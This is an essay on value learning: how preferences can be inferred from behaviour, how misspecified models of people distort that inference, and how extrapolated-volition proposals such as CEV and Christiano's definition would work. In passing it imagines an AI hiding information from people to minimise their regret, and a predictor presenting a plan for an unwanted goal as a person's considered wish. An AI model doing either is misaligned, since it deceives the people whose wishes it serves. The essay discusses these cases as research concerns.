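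Alice may call Bob's bet in poker because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may call because she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win big and has decided from his confidence that he must have the better hand. She calls in both cases, even though she wants opposite outcomes.

Her thought process could show whether she wants the money or wants Bob to win. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants him to win.

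A model that copied Alice's decision process could therefore reveal what she wants, but only if the observer could tell which activity in her brain represents her chance of winning. Brain activity isn't labelled with what it represents, and an observer who misinterprets it will also misjudge her preferences.

### The assumptions people share

Nobody thinks that Ann is a self-defeating salad-lover. People attribute preferences to one another all the time, and they largely agree on them. For example, hardly anyone would say that people whose social security numbers end in high digits value chocolate more, and nearly everyone calls the effect a bias.

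Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to people as much as to machines. If people agree about one another's preferences, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a preference and what as a mistake. One, which is part of the belief-desire model, is that people's actions usually make sense given what they believe and want. Someone who predicts Ann's choices by imagining themselves in her place makes another, that her mind works roughly like theirs. Either assumption is enough to dismiss the hypothesis of a self-defeating salad-lover.

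Shared assumptions help less in less absurd cases. Suppose Ann says every morning that she is starting a diet, and eats cake every lunchtime. One friend thinks the cake is a lapse and that she would be grateful if someone hid it. Another thinks she enjoys cake and talks about dieting because her colleagues do. The friends could agree about everything she will say and do for the rest of her life and still disagree about whether to hide the cake.

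Armstrong has tried to write some of these assumptions down, starting with regret. People often express regret when something turns out differently from what they wanted, so one could assume that their regret reveals their preferences. In his example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. Without any assumptions, these statements are just noises that the person makes in certain circumstances. If we assume that expressions of regret are truthful, we can infer that the person prefers the sword.

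Even then, the person might want the sword, want to hide this, and fail completely at lying. Suppose they can also act to raise or lower their chance of getting the sword, and they consistently try to get it. They could still be rational about getting swords and irrational about discussing them, but a planner that behaves so differently in the two cases is more complicated. A preference for simplicity therefore becomes useful again once someone has supplied the assumption about regret.

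The assumption doesn't always hold. Someone given an iPhone by a beloved but formal aunt will say they are delighted with it, whether or not they are. We could add an exception for politeness, but we would need many more, and a long list of exceptions would again make it hard to tell complicated biases from complicated preferences. Armstrong suggests asking people when their own and other people's regret is genuine, which means assuming that they answer correctly. He also warns against relying on regret alone, since a machine might then try to minimise regret, for example by keeping people from finding out what they had missed.

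A normative assumption is used to choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour, so no experiment can show that it is true. Armstrong treats such assumptions as part of the definition of what a person wants, and people have to judge whether that definition is a good one. Extrapolation depends heavily on these assumptions. For example, Yudkowsky treated Fred's hatred of Steve as an error when he removed it before asking what Fred wanted. Fred's own belief that hatred is never a reason to kill supports this, but somebody still had to decide that the belief counted for more than the hatred.

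An imitator doesn't have to make such decisions, because its score improves if it copies Ann's lapses along with everything else. A machine meant to do better than Ann at getting what she wants has to leave out some of her behaviour, and more examples of her behaviour don't show which parts. This makes modelling her mistakes much harder than predicting her.

### When the model of mistakes is wrong

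Researchers choose a model of how people make mistakes and infer preferences as if it were correct. They usually assume that people act optimally or are noisily rational. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), these standard models are well known to be wrong in most applications.

The resulting errors can be systematic. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone steering a robotic arm with unfamiliar controls. The arm keeps going to the wrong place, and a robot that assumes the person knows what they are doing concludes that they want it there. Similarly, a smoker may care very little about what happens to her in thirty years. If we assume that she cares a lot, we will conclude that she gets extraordinary pleasure from cigarettes.

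In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various known biases and tested how well a robot could infer what they wanted. When the robot knew which bias a person had, the bias made inference harder in some cases and easier in others.

A person's mistakes show how strong her preferences are, provided the observer knows how she makes them. If she is perfectly rational and prefers cake to salad, she takes the cake every time, whether she slightly prefers it or adores it. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she takes the cake 73% of the time when it is worth 1 more to her than the salad, and 95% of the time when it is worth 3 more.

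The robot's mistaken assumption that everyone was noisily rational did much more damage than any difference between one bias and another. In one example, a person who can see only a few steps ahead moves around a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. They see the bottom reward and head for it. A noisily rational person would probably go that way only if the bottom reward were worth at least nearly as much as the top one, so the robot overestimates how much this person likes the bottom reward.

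These were large mistakes about how people choose, but Skalse and Abate concluded from a mathematical analysis that even very mild errors in a model of how someone chooses can lead to very large errors about their preferences. They considered slight changes in the observed behaviour as well as wrong values for quantities such as how much a person discounts the future.

Suppose Ann slightly prefers black tea to green and would choose it 52% of the time if the cups' positions made no difference. The green tea is always on the right, and a weak habit of reaching to the right lowers the figure to 48%. A noisy-rational model that leaves out the habit takes 48% as the measure of her preference. It is off by only four percentage points, but it concludes that she prefers green tea.

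How bad this is depends on how we measure it. Skalse and Abate use a measure that is zero only if two reward functions rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. The ordinary distance between the functions would be misleading. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes that distance large without changing what the person wants, while two functions with tiny rewards can be close together and represent opposite preferences. But because Skalse and Abate's measure ignores scale, it treats reversing a person's weak preferences as just as serious as reversing her strong ones. Ann loses very little if someone hands her a green tea, though she loses more if a machine wrongly learns that she prefers green tea and stops buying black.

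Hong and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion, but they also proved a discouraging theorem about actions that vary continuously, such as turning a steering wheel to any angle. For any set of observed actions and any assumed model of the person, the real person could differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, and the inferred reward would still have a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

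The construction is rather contrived, because real people are unlikely to have the tendencies it assumes. If someone turned the wheel by exactly 10.3 degrees, it assumes they had a strong tendency to choose exactly 10.3 degrees and almost no extra tendency to choose 10.2 or 10.4. This spike is so narrow that the model is hardly wrong overall, but it is wrong at exactly the angles in the data.

Hong and colleagues then ruled out such spikes by assuming that behaviour changes smoothly with what the person wants. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate even better should never cause them to switch to vanilla. Under this assumption they proved a limit on the average error:

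expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of the person

The model's error is the average difference between its probabilities and the person's real ones, measured by KL divergence. The number c reflects how sharply the evidence favours the best-fitting reward over others. If c is 0.5 and the model's error is 0.01, the squared error in the reward is at most 0.04 on average. Halving the model's error halves this limit, so better models of people would help. But if c is 0.001 and the model's error is still 0.01, the limit is 20, which may be too high to be useful.

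In experiments with simple grids and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model of the human didn't cause large errors in the inferred reward, whether the biases were simulated or came from real players. This is encouraging, but these tasks didn't involve people's deepest values.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between rewards and never establish whether the smoothness assumption usually holds. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem in which it fails. Their proof also assumes that the data single out one reward function once the true model of the person is known, which is often false. Both papers could be right, since one is mostly about what can go wrong and the other is about what happens when behaviour meets the proof's assumptions. Neither helps us choose between the cake-lover and the self-defeating salad-lover,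 because those explanations use very different models of Ann to predict exactly the same behaviour.

One could try to learn a model of people's mistakes from data instead of assuming one. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it promising to start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it until it fits someone who is systematically irrational. The starting point acts as a normative assumption, since it favours explanations in which the person is mostly sensible. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and others (2019) tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

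### Choices in situations nobody has observed

So far the observer has known what Ann would do in every situation. Real observers see only some situations, which causes a separate problem even when they know exactly what someone wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem for AI agents that always choose what they believe is best and that correctly understand the effects of their actions in the environment where people have observed them.

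Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI chooses B. About 40% of the patients have good blood pressure. Among these, B works for everyone and A for half. The AI then has to treat patients who are also taking a drug that gives all of them good blood pressure.

It is tempting to predict that the AI will choose B, since B did so well for patients with good blood pressure. But nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment if the drug improved theirs. Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs that the AI could have, both of which match everything observed so far:

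| The AI's beliefs | Success of A with the drug | Success of B with the drug | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second possibility | 80% | 40% | A |

In the second possibility, A works for all the patients whose blood pressure the drug improved, and B works for none of them. This is an extreme assumption, but the AI's past behaviour doesn't rule it out.

Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when past behaviour does rule out a choice, which depends partly on how common the new situation already was. If 90% of patients had naturally had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, B would have worked for at least 90% of everyone taking the drug. A would have failed for at least 45%, so it could have worked for at most 55%. We could then be sure that the AI would choose B. With these success rates, the prediction becomes certain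 once more than two thirds of patients naturally have good blood pressure.

Observing the AI in several environments also narrows the possibilities. But if the AI learns only that its surroundings have changed, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any choice. The same is true if the AI is pursuing a goal other than the one observers have measured, and they know nothing about how the two are related.

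Unlike the agents in the theorems, people often have wrong beliefs and don't always choose what they think is best. This makes their behaviour less informative, so the limits for people should be at least as severe. But the theorems concern the worst case. A doctor who knows how the drug works could dismiss some of the possible beliefs as silly, just as people dismiss the self-defeating salad-lover.

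Extrapolating Fred's preferences has the same limit if we have watched him make choices for years, but never after he learned something that overturned his view of the world.

### Values and the features that accompany them

A related problem arises when a language model learns someone's preferences from examples. Suppose a woman keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain her options, and they all happen to be family doctors. The model could infer that she values having a say in her treatment, or that she likes family doctors. These inferences lead to different recommendations when she needs a surgeon.

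In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test from cases like this. They used 11 values, such as fairness, keeping promises and respect for tradition, and 20 pairs of surface features that people considered shallow, such as formal and informal address. A language model saw 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user between two AI assistants. The user always picked the assistant with a particular value and surface feature. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and speaks formally to one that is fair and speaks informally.

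The test then swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. The score is the share of cases in which the model followed the value, so random guessing would score 0.50.

The nine models averaged 0.30, and all scored below 0.50, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. More examples didn't help, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

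The examples support both explanations equally well, so a score of 0.30 doesn't mean that the models were wrong 70% of the time. Some people really do care more about how an assistant speaks to them than about its principles, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. The theorem about cake shows that something other than evidence has to break such a tie. The scores show which explanation the models' predictions tend to follow when that happens.

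More worryingly, the average rose only to 0.33 when the researchers explicitly told the models to follow the underlying value. The models did well when told which values the options represented, so their main difficulty seems to be inferring the value behind a pattern of choices. People who were told the user's value picked the matching option 91% of the time, but this was an easier task than the one the models failed.

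In ordinary life the assistant could often break the tie easily, for example by asking the woman whether she would rather see a surgeon who explains everything or a family doctor who explains nothing. If she chose the surgeon, that would be good evidence that she cares about the explanations. But it wouldn't show whether she would still care about them after learning how the surgeon's patients had fared.

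## Predicting what a person would want after learning and reflection

The woman might learn how the surgeon's patients had fared, hear an argument she had never considered, think about the choice for a month, or become a more patient person who no longer minds a doctor in a hurry. Extrapolation can involve any of these changes, and each requires the model to contain something that may not be needed to predict her next choice. A list of every answer she has ever given might predict her next answer quite well, but it would not show how she would respond to a new fact.

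### New facts

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is actually a simple robot with no consciousness, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. A model that predicts this has to include Alfred's belief that the puppy can feel and the fact that his concern depends on that belief. If he mainly enjoyed throwing sticks for it, learning that it was a robot would matter much less to him.

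Links like this could help predict values that nobody has seen Alfred act on. People care about far more than they can show through their behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls predicting the rest "the value generalization problem". He argues that human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others, so a model can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. If Alfred cares about the puppy because he thinks it can suffer, he probably objects to kicking a stranger's cat. The same structure would help predict which of his wishes change when a belief turns out to be false. It would help less with tastes that don't depend on anything else he wants.

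Even when a preference clearly depends on a belief, it may be unclear how strongly. Suppose a man wants CPR because he thinks that 60% of patients survive it, while the true figure for someone like him is 15%. There is presumably some survival rate below which he would refuse it. His present wish shows only that this threshold is below 60%. If every value from 0% to 60% is equally likely, the chance that he would still want CPR knowing the true figure is 15/60, or 25%. If he says that he would also want it at a 30% survival rate, the chance rises to 50%. We can therefore learn more from one well-chosen hypothetical question than from repeating the original question any number of times.

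New facts are also the easiest change to test, because we can predict what someone will say, tell them the fact and ask again. Murphy, Burrows and colleagues asked older patients whether they would want CPR, told them how likely they would be to survive, and asked again (*The Influence of the Probability of Survival on Patients' Preferences Regarding Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, 1994). Considerably fewer wanted it the second time. The study did not try to predict the patients' answers.

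An experiment like this also tests whether the man believes the true figure, which the extrapolation assumes. A real patient may think that the doctor is being gloomy, or that he himself is tougher than most. If he moves only halfway towards the true figure, from 60% to 37.5%, the chance that he still asks for CPR is 62.5%. A model could therefore be right about what he would want if he believed the true figure, but wrong about his second answer. Asking him what he now thinks his chances are would help to show whether a wrong prediction was due to the model or to his disbelief.

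### More argument

Another of Carlsmith's characters, Cindy, considers herself an average utilitarian, which means she thinks we should make the average person's life as good as possible. He imagines that she would abandon this view if she learned more about its counterintuitive implications. For example, it implies that if everyone alive were in agony, we could improve matters by creating more people in slightly milder agony. Cindy would be learning what follows from something she already believes, rather than a new fact about the world.

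To predict her response, a model needs to represent how firmly she holds the theory and how firmly she rejects the implication. Someone else with the same two opinions might keep the theory and accept the implication, however strange it seemed. Their earlier choices may not show how either person would respond, because neither had faced the conflict before.

Predicting the result of reflection also requires deciding which arguments count. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* allows more time to consider arguments only "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". A speech might convince Ann by frightening her, or by repeating a slogan until it seemed obvious. An accurate model would predict that the speech would work, but deciding whether to include its effect in the extrapolation would still require another normative assumption.

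There is some good evidence that moral arguments can change what people do. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, assigned students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article on its topic and discussed it in class. Afterwards, students in the meat group were more likely than the others to say that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, though most still didn't. In receipts from campus restaurants, the share of purchases containing meat fell modestly in the meat group and stayed the same in the charity group.

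The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from the kind of student who chooses to study vegetarianism. But the result is an average, and we can't tell from it which students would change their minds. The two measures could also disagree about whether a student was persuaded, for example if she called meat unethical but kept buying it. And the students heard one set of arguments over a short period, so a good reply might have changed some of them back.

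Deliberative polls expose people to a wider range of arguments. For America in One Room in 2019, researchers gathered several hundred voters from across the United States for a long weekend. The voters read briefing materials for and against various policies, discussed them in small groups with moderators, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) compared the voters' answers before and after the weekend with those of a control group that didn't attend, in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. For instance, Republicans became less keen on some strict immigration policies, and Democrats became less keen on some ambitious spending programmes.

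This suggests that people's views after deliberating can differ a good deal from the views they started with. However, the weekend combined new facts, arguments, time and contact with people from the other party, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The average can also miss most individual changes. If 15 out of 100 voters switch from yes to no and another 15 switch from no to yes, the poll result stays the same, but someone predicting each voter's view would have to predict 30 changes.

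Data like this could be used to test whether a language model can predict changes of mind. The model would get each voter's answers from before the weekend and predict their answers afterwards. The percentage of answers it predicts correctly would be a poor measure of this ability. Suppose 20 of 100 voters change their answer to a question. Predicting that nobody will change is right 80% of the time. A model that picks 20 voters as likely to change, and is right about 10 of them, also scores 80%, because it wrongly picks 10 voters and misses 10 others. But it found half of the people who changed, and picking 20 voters at random would find only four on average.

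Some voters would also have changed their answers without deliberating. In the interview study by Park and colleagues, people contradicted about a fifth of their own survey answers two weeks later. The test would therefore need a control group like the one in America in One Room. Otherwise a model might get credit for merely identifying people who answer carelessly.

### Longer thought

People can change their minds just by working out what follows from what they already know. To predict how their views will change, a model needs to represent how they look for ideas, which ones they notice, and when they stop looking.

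Sometimes a predictor can skip these details because it can find the answer in its own way. If Ann is good at arithmetic and we want to predict what she will say 37 × 43 is, we still have to multiply the numbers, but we can use any method to get 1,591. If she often makes mistakes, we also need to know how she multiplies.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor relayed online Nate Soares's argument for a general version of this point. Suppose a system accurately predicts the plans a person will make. Simulating the person physically would take far too much computation, so the system more plausibly works out what the person is trying to achieve and then uses its own ability to plan towards the same goal. In that case, we can't be confident in its predictions without understanding how it plans.

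Someone replied that an approximate model of a person's thinking, far short of a whole-brain model, would predict most of that person's behaviour. A computer can learn to predict the weather without being given a special faculty for it, and the same might be true of planning. Taylor agreed that a neural network could learn to plan from data, so the two disagreed mainly about whether people need to understand how the network plans before they can trust its predictions.

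Taylor argued that people working on a hard question keep deciding what to think about next, and that a predictor that makes those decisions badly will waste effort on thoughts that don't help. She considered this clear for two weeks of thinking but less clear for a minute, because recognising familiar patterns might be enough to predict a minute's thought.

Both of them seem to be right, but about different predictions. Imagine a mathematician who spends two weeks on an unsolved problem. A coarse model can predict that she will work mostly at her desk and discard the obviously hopeless ideas. To predict which proof she will find, a predictor has to find the proof itself. Similarly, we can predict that Fred would still dislike pain after two weeks of reflection without working through his thoughts. But if his conclusion depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, a predictor has to come up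 with the idea, or at least know enough about it to see where it leads.

A predictor that can do this might also be dangerous if it is only fairly accurate. Taylor worried about a system that is very good at planning but mediocre at working out what a person is planning for. The wrong goal might lead to the same plans as the right one during training, but later produce a competent plan for something the person never wanted, presented as what they would decide after long thought. She added that a very accurate predictor would be safe, and that she wasn't completely convinced by the argument she was relaying.

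We can test predictions of what Ann will think after an hour, a week or a month by waiting. A model that can't predict a month of her thinking is unlikely to predict fifty years of it. But success over a month doesn't guarantee success over decades, because small errors have longer to build up and Ann may come to care about different things.

### Changing oneself

Carlsmith also describes Betty, who feels passionately about a cause. If she knew that her passion came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers, she would reject it. A model of Betty therefore needs to include both where her passion came from and how she feels about having passions with that kind of origin. Another person might learn the same thing about herself and not mind, since people join good causes for all sorts of reasons.

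In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel rewrites Yudkowsky's story about Fred and Steve to show how uncomfortable this kind of correction can be. In the new version, Fred has decided to marry Susie. He says he wants to marry her because she is clever and attractive, but the real reason is that she reminds him of his mother. He also believes that sex appeal is never a good reason to marry, and hopes to become someone who feels no lust. If he were less attracted to his mother, the idea of marrying Susie would disgust him. The reasoning that removed Steve's murder from Fred's volition should therefore remove the marriage too.

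Most people would be far more reluctant to overrule the marriage than the murder. This may be because murder is wrong whatever Fred wants. If so, the original story was persuasive partly for reasons unrelated to his volition. Goertzel adds that the verdict on Susie could depend on how one weights Fred's various wishes. He also thinks that discovering such things for himself is part of what makes Fred who he is, and that a machine that did it for him would take this away.

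People asked how they expect to change may predict too little change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked thousands of adults either how much they would change over the next ten years or how much they had changed over the last ten. People generally reported more change in their personality, values and preferences than people ten years younger expected. The psychologists concluded that people tend to see their present selves as more or less finished.

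But the older people may have exaggerated how much they had changed, since they were relying on memory. Asking people to predict their future answers also creates a statistical problem. Suppose everyone's interest in adventure goes up or down by one point over ten years, with equal probability. Someone who knows this should still give her present score as her forecast, because its average squared error is 1, compared with 2 if she guesses one point up. She would appear to expect no change even though she is certain she will change. The study may therefore overstate how wrong people are, but that gives us little reason to rely on their forecasts. The statistical problem is also a reason to ask people for a range of possible future selves instead of a single best guess.

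The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a deeper difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014), arguing that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. Suppose Ann doesn't want children, and we ask what she would want if she knew what being a parent would be like for her. On Paul's view, she could know this only by becoming a parent, and that might also change her preferences. If it did, we would be using the preferences of a mother who loves her particular child to judge what Ann wants now.

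One reply is that people can learn from others who have had the experience. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that Ann can estimate the probability of each value she might place on parenthood, then average the values, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose there is a 70% chance that she would value it at 10 and a 30% chance that she would value it at −20. The average is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

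This deals reasonably well with Ann's ignorance, but not with the change in what she cares about. If she now rates parenthood at −5, her present and future selves still disagree. Pettigrew (2019), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and future selves. Weighting the present −5 and the future 1 equally gives −2, which counts against having a child, but putting 90% of the weight on the future self gives 0.4, which counts in favour. Even if we could forecast Ann's future feelings perfectly, we would still have to decide which weights to use.

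Whether she is glad afterwards doesn't settle the question either. She might be equally glad with or without a child, like the person who would have been happy in either Detroit or Salt Lake City.

### When the order matters

An extrapolation would usually combine many of these changes, and their order can affect the result. Goertzel noticed something similar in experiments with PLN, a computer system for reasoning with probabilities. He repaired a set of inconsistent beliefs step by step, each time replacing one belief with another that was more consistent with the rest. Sometimes the result was very different from the original set, even though there was a consistent set fairly close to it.

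His blog post doesn't include the beliefs he used, but a small example shows how this can happen. Suppose Ann believes that it is wrong to kill animals for food, but also that it is fine to eat beef, pork, lamb, chicken and fish. The principle conflicts with all five of her beliefs about specific foods. Suppose also that she would have no other reason to reject any of these foods.

If Ann starts by checking her belief about beef against her principle, she decides that eating beef is wrong. She does the same for the other four meats and becomes a vegetarian, having changed five beliefs. If she starts with the principle instead, she finds that it conflicts with five of her beliefs and agrees with none, so she drops it and becomes consistent after changing only one belief.

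The result depends on when Ann gets to the principle. If she has already rejected three or more of the foods, most of her other beliefs support the principle and she keeps it. If she has rejected two or fewer, most of her other beliefs count against it, so she drops it and later goes back to accepting any food she had rejected. In a random order, the principle is equally likely to come in any of the six positions. Ann therefore has a 50% chance of becoming a vegetarian and a 50% chance of giving up the principle, even though her starting beliefs and her method are the same either way.

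One could avoid this by always choosing the consistent set that requires the fewest changes. Ann would then always drop the principle, but the number of changes is a poor basis for settling the ethics of meat. She may care more about the principle than about all five foods together, and splitting "fish" into cod, tuna and salmon would change the count without changing anything she believes. Goertzel says his experiment was not quite the same thing as CEV, but it does show that a series of sensible corrections can end far from where it started even when it didn't have to.

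Real people's moral judgements also depend on the order in which they consider cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and other people moral dilemmas in different orders, and the order influenced both groups' judgements. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so an arbitrary feature of the questionnaire affected the kind of belief that people use to correct their other beliefs. The experiment doesn't show that the effect would survive years of further thought, when the philosophers could reconsider the dilemmas in every order.

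A commenter on Oleg Trott's forum post *Alignment* has collected many objections to CEV, several of which concern path dependence. In that list, Marcello argues that your mood when you hear an argument could affect whether you come to trust it. Richard Ngo argues that there is no standard way to "scale up" a human being, so anyone who wants a cleverer or better-informed model of a person has to choose among many possible modifications. Wei Dai argues that people given different life experiences end up with different values. Even a completely accurate model would face all three problems, because it would correctly predict a different result for each mood, modification or life.

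### Idealised selves that disagree

Carlsmith examines the view that what someone should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value. If different ways of idealising Ann produce selves who disagree, someone who holds this view needs a way to choose between them, and he argues that there may be none. Each self could be well informed, consistent and thoughtful, and there might be no further fact about which of them represents the real Ann. Asking the selves to decide doesn't help if each one endorses the process that produced it.

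Carlsmith concludes that the person has to choose part of the answer and can't discover all of it by consulting an ideal self. Ann could still learn a great deal from her possible selves. If the vegetarian Ann and the Ann who gave up the principle each explained how they reached their views, she might find one explanation much more convincing. But then the present Ann would be using her own judgement to settle part of a question that the idealised selves were supposed to settle.

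A commenter under *Alignment* accepts that human values depend on the path and that CEV therefore couldn't produce a single best answer, but doesn't think this matters much. The commenter argues that people would love many possible worlds compared with the present one, and that picking one of these at random would be a very good outcome. This reply is strong if the selves disagree about which good world to choose, but weaker if one self regards another's favourite world as a catastrophe, as the vegetarian Ann might if it were full of factory farms.

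Another commenter guesses that extrapolation is fairly stable at first, for example if someone becomes twice as clever and thinks for ten times as long with access to ten times as much information, but that it might have no single end point with unlimited thought. The commenter compares this to walking downhill into a valley with many small hollows in its floor. Almost everyone reaches the valley, but they end up in different hollows. The commenter therefore suggests extrapolating only a moderate distance. Nobody has measured how stable extrapolation is, and the example of Ann's diet shows that it can split early towards two very different outcomes.

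### Christiano's definition

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining a person's values as whatever a simulated version of them would decide after reflecting in good conditions. He presented this as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving a machine a way to work out what is valuable instead of telling it directly.

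The definition combines a mathematical model of one person with a favourable environment in which the simulated person can think for a very long time with powerful computing resources. In the forum thread *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano describes the model as the simplest one that fits observations of what goes into the person's mind and what comes out. Whatever the simulated person finally produces defines the goal.

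*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition is exact, but nobody could ever count the primes. A standard theorem still implies that about one in every 8.8 × 10²⁹ numbers up to that size is prime, but we don't know whether n is odd or even. Christiano similarly hoped that an AI could reason about the result of the reflection without running it. Some features of the result might be easy to work out, though others might be as hard to predict as the last digit of n.

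The AI would therefore have to act while uncertain about the result. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano suggests applying the definition to actions as well as to possible worlds, so that the value of an action is how good he would judge it after idealised reflection. Suppose an AI thinks the reflecting person has a 90% chance of rating some drastic action at 1 and a 10% chance of rating it at −100. The expected rating is −9.1, so if doing nothing is rated 0, the AI should prefer to do nothing, even though the person would probably approve of the action.

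An advantage of this approach is that the simulated Ann can sort her own behaviour into preferences and mistakes, whereas someone looking for the right planner-reward pair has to do this beforehand. A critic in *extrapolating values without outsourcing* complains that this formalises handing the work to simulated people and leaves out how the extrapolation happens. The critic would rather have neuroscientists identify the procedure people use to make decisions, and then idealise that procedure by its own standards. That would be more informative if it worked, but those standards could conflict, as Fred's did when he hated Steve and disapproved of hatred.

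People sometimes worry that a mind is too fragile to specify like this, since a slightly wrong simulation might behave nothing like the person. Christiano replies in the forum thread that fragility makes the job easier, because if small errors lead to obviously bad predictions, observations will quickly rule out the faulty models. This is convincing for errors that show up in ordinary life. But an error that mattered only after a century alone with a powerful computer would not show up in observations of someone who had never been in that situation.

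The definition also gives a single answer only because someone has to choose every condition that could change it, including the person, the environment, the books in it and the day the simulation begins. If the simulated Ann would become a vegetarian after starting on a Monday but not after starting on a Tuesday, the definition would still be precise, but we would have little reason to favour Monday's answer over Tuesday's.

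### Asking a language model what a wiser person would want

Trying this with a language model takes far fewer resources. In *Alignment*, Trott suggests giving a very capable model the goal of doing what a particular person would have wanted it to do after "having considered this carefully for a while". He expects the model to understand this goal better as it becomes smarter.

One reply is that a base model only predicts text, so if a prompt asks what a wiser Ann would want, the model produces whatever text would probably follow that prompt on the internet. The commenter gives the example of a page headed "Notes From a Prompt Factory". There are no prompt factories, so text with that heading is fiction, and a better model will continue it as fiction more reliably. A base model can give a good proof that there are infinitely many primes because most of the proofs online are correct, but its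 blueprint for a working fusion power plant will be wrong or made up because every blueprint it could have seen was.

No text records what Ann wants after fifty years of ideal reflection. Many novels, sermons and advice columns describe wise old women, though, and in much of this writing wisdom means caring less about money and more about friends. A model could give this answer for Ann without using any information about her. The answer might be right, which would make it harder to notice that the model would have given the same answer for anyone.

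The assistants that most people use have had further training, so they don't simply continue a text. In mathematics, a company can reward a model for proofs that a computer has checked, and the model can learn to produce proofs that nobody has written before. No similar check exists for a claim about what Ann would want after reflection. If human raters score the answers, the model will learn to give answers that sound wise to the raters.

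One way to look for this problem is to ask the model about many different people. Suppose a hundred people disagree about eating meat, and the model predicts that 98 of them would oppose it after a weekend of reading and discussion. The arguments may be strong enough to persuade that many, so the prediction has to be compared with what the same people conclude after a weekend of deliberation. If only 60 opposed it, the model would have been applying a Generic picture of a thoughtful person, possibly drawn from the internet, to nearly everyone.

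## How accurate a model of human values has to be

How accurate a model of human values has to be depends on what it will be used for. For example, a model might predict that 98 people in 100 would oppose eating meat after a weekend of discussion, when only 60 would. A canteen manager could still safely use that prediction to decide whether to offer a vegetarian dish, because 60 is enough to justify one. A government that planned to ban meat if at least 90 would oppose eating it could not safely use the prediction, because it would impose the ban even though its threshold had not been met.

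### A few emergency measures

Readers often asked how accurate and detailed CEV's model of humanity would have to be. Yudkowsky replied that it might not need much detail for his purposes. The AI would be estimating the wishes of a whole population, so it wouldn't have to be right about any one person. It would also be estimating a range of possible wishes rather than a single answer. And he guessed that people would want the AI to provide "emergency first aid" and leave them to decide the rest of their future.

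The AI would then look for measures acceptable across the whole range of things people might turn out to want, even if they are nobody's favourite. A cure for malaria, for instance, would probably be welcome whether people eventually wanted to live for 150 years or for 1,000. Yudkowsky thinks that "extremely gross modeling from a tiny information base" might be enough to predict some wishes of this kind.

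He would also demand more accuracy before the AI does something than before it prevents something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He doesn't think this would justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but he thinks it would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

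This difference can be justified if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, and so can rejecting a drastic action that people would probably approve of. Suppose an irreversible project would gain 1 if people wanted it on reflection and lose 20 if they didn't. It is worth starting only if the chance that they would want it is above 20/21, or about 95%, so a 10% chance that they would regret it is enough to justify blocking it.

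The argument assumes that inaction does fairly little harm, which is often false in an emergency. Blocking a vaccine during an epidemic, for example, is no safer than approving it. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky himself worries that requiring too much agreement for large changes could leave people stuck with the programmers' first design.

If the possible answers scattered too widely, he would let the AI try extrapolating to a different distance, or taking the steps in a different order, before it stopped. But he wouldn't let it search through procedures until one gave a confident answer.

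### Estimating a population's wishes from poor predictions

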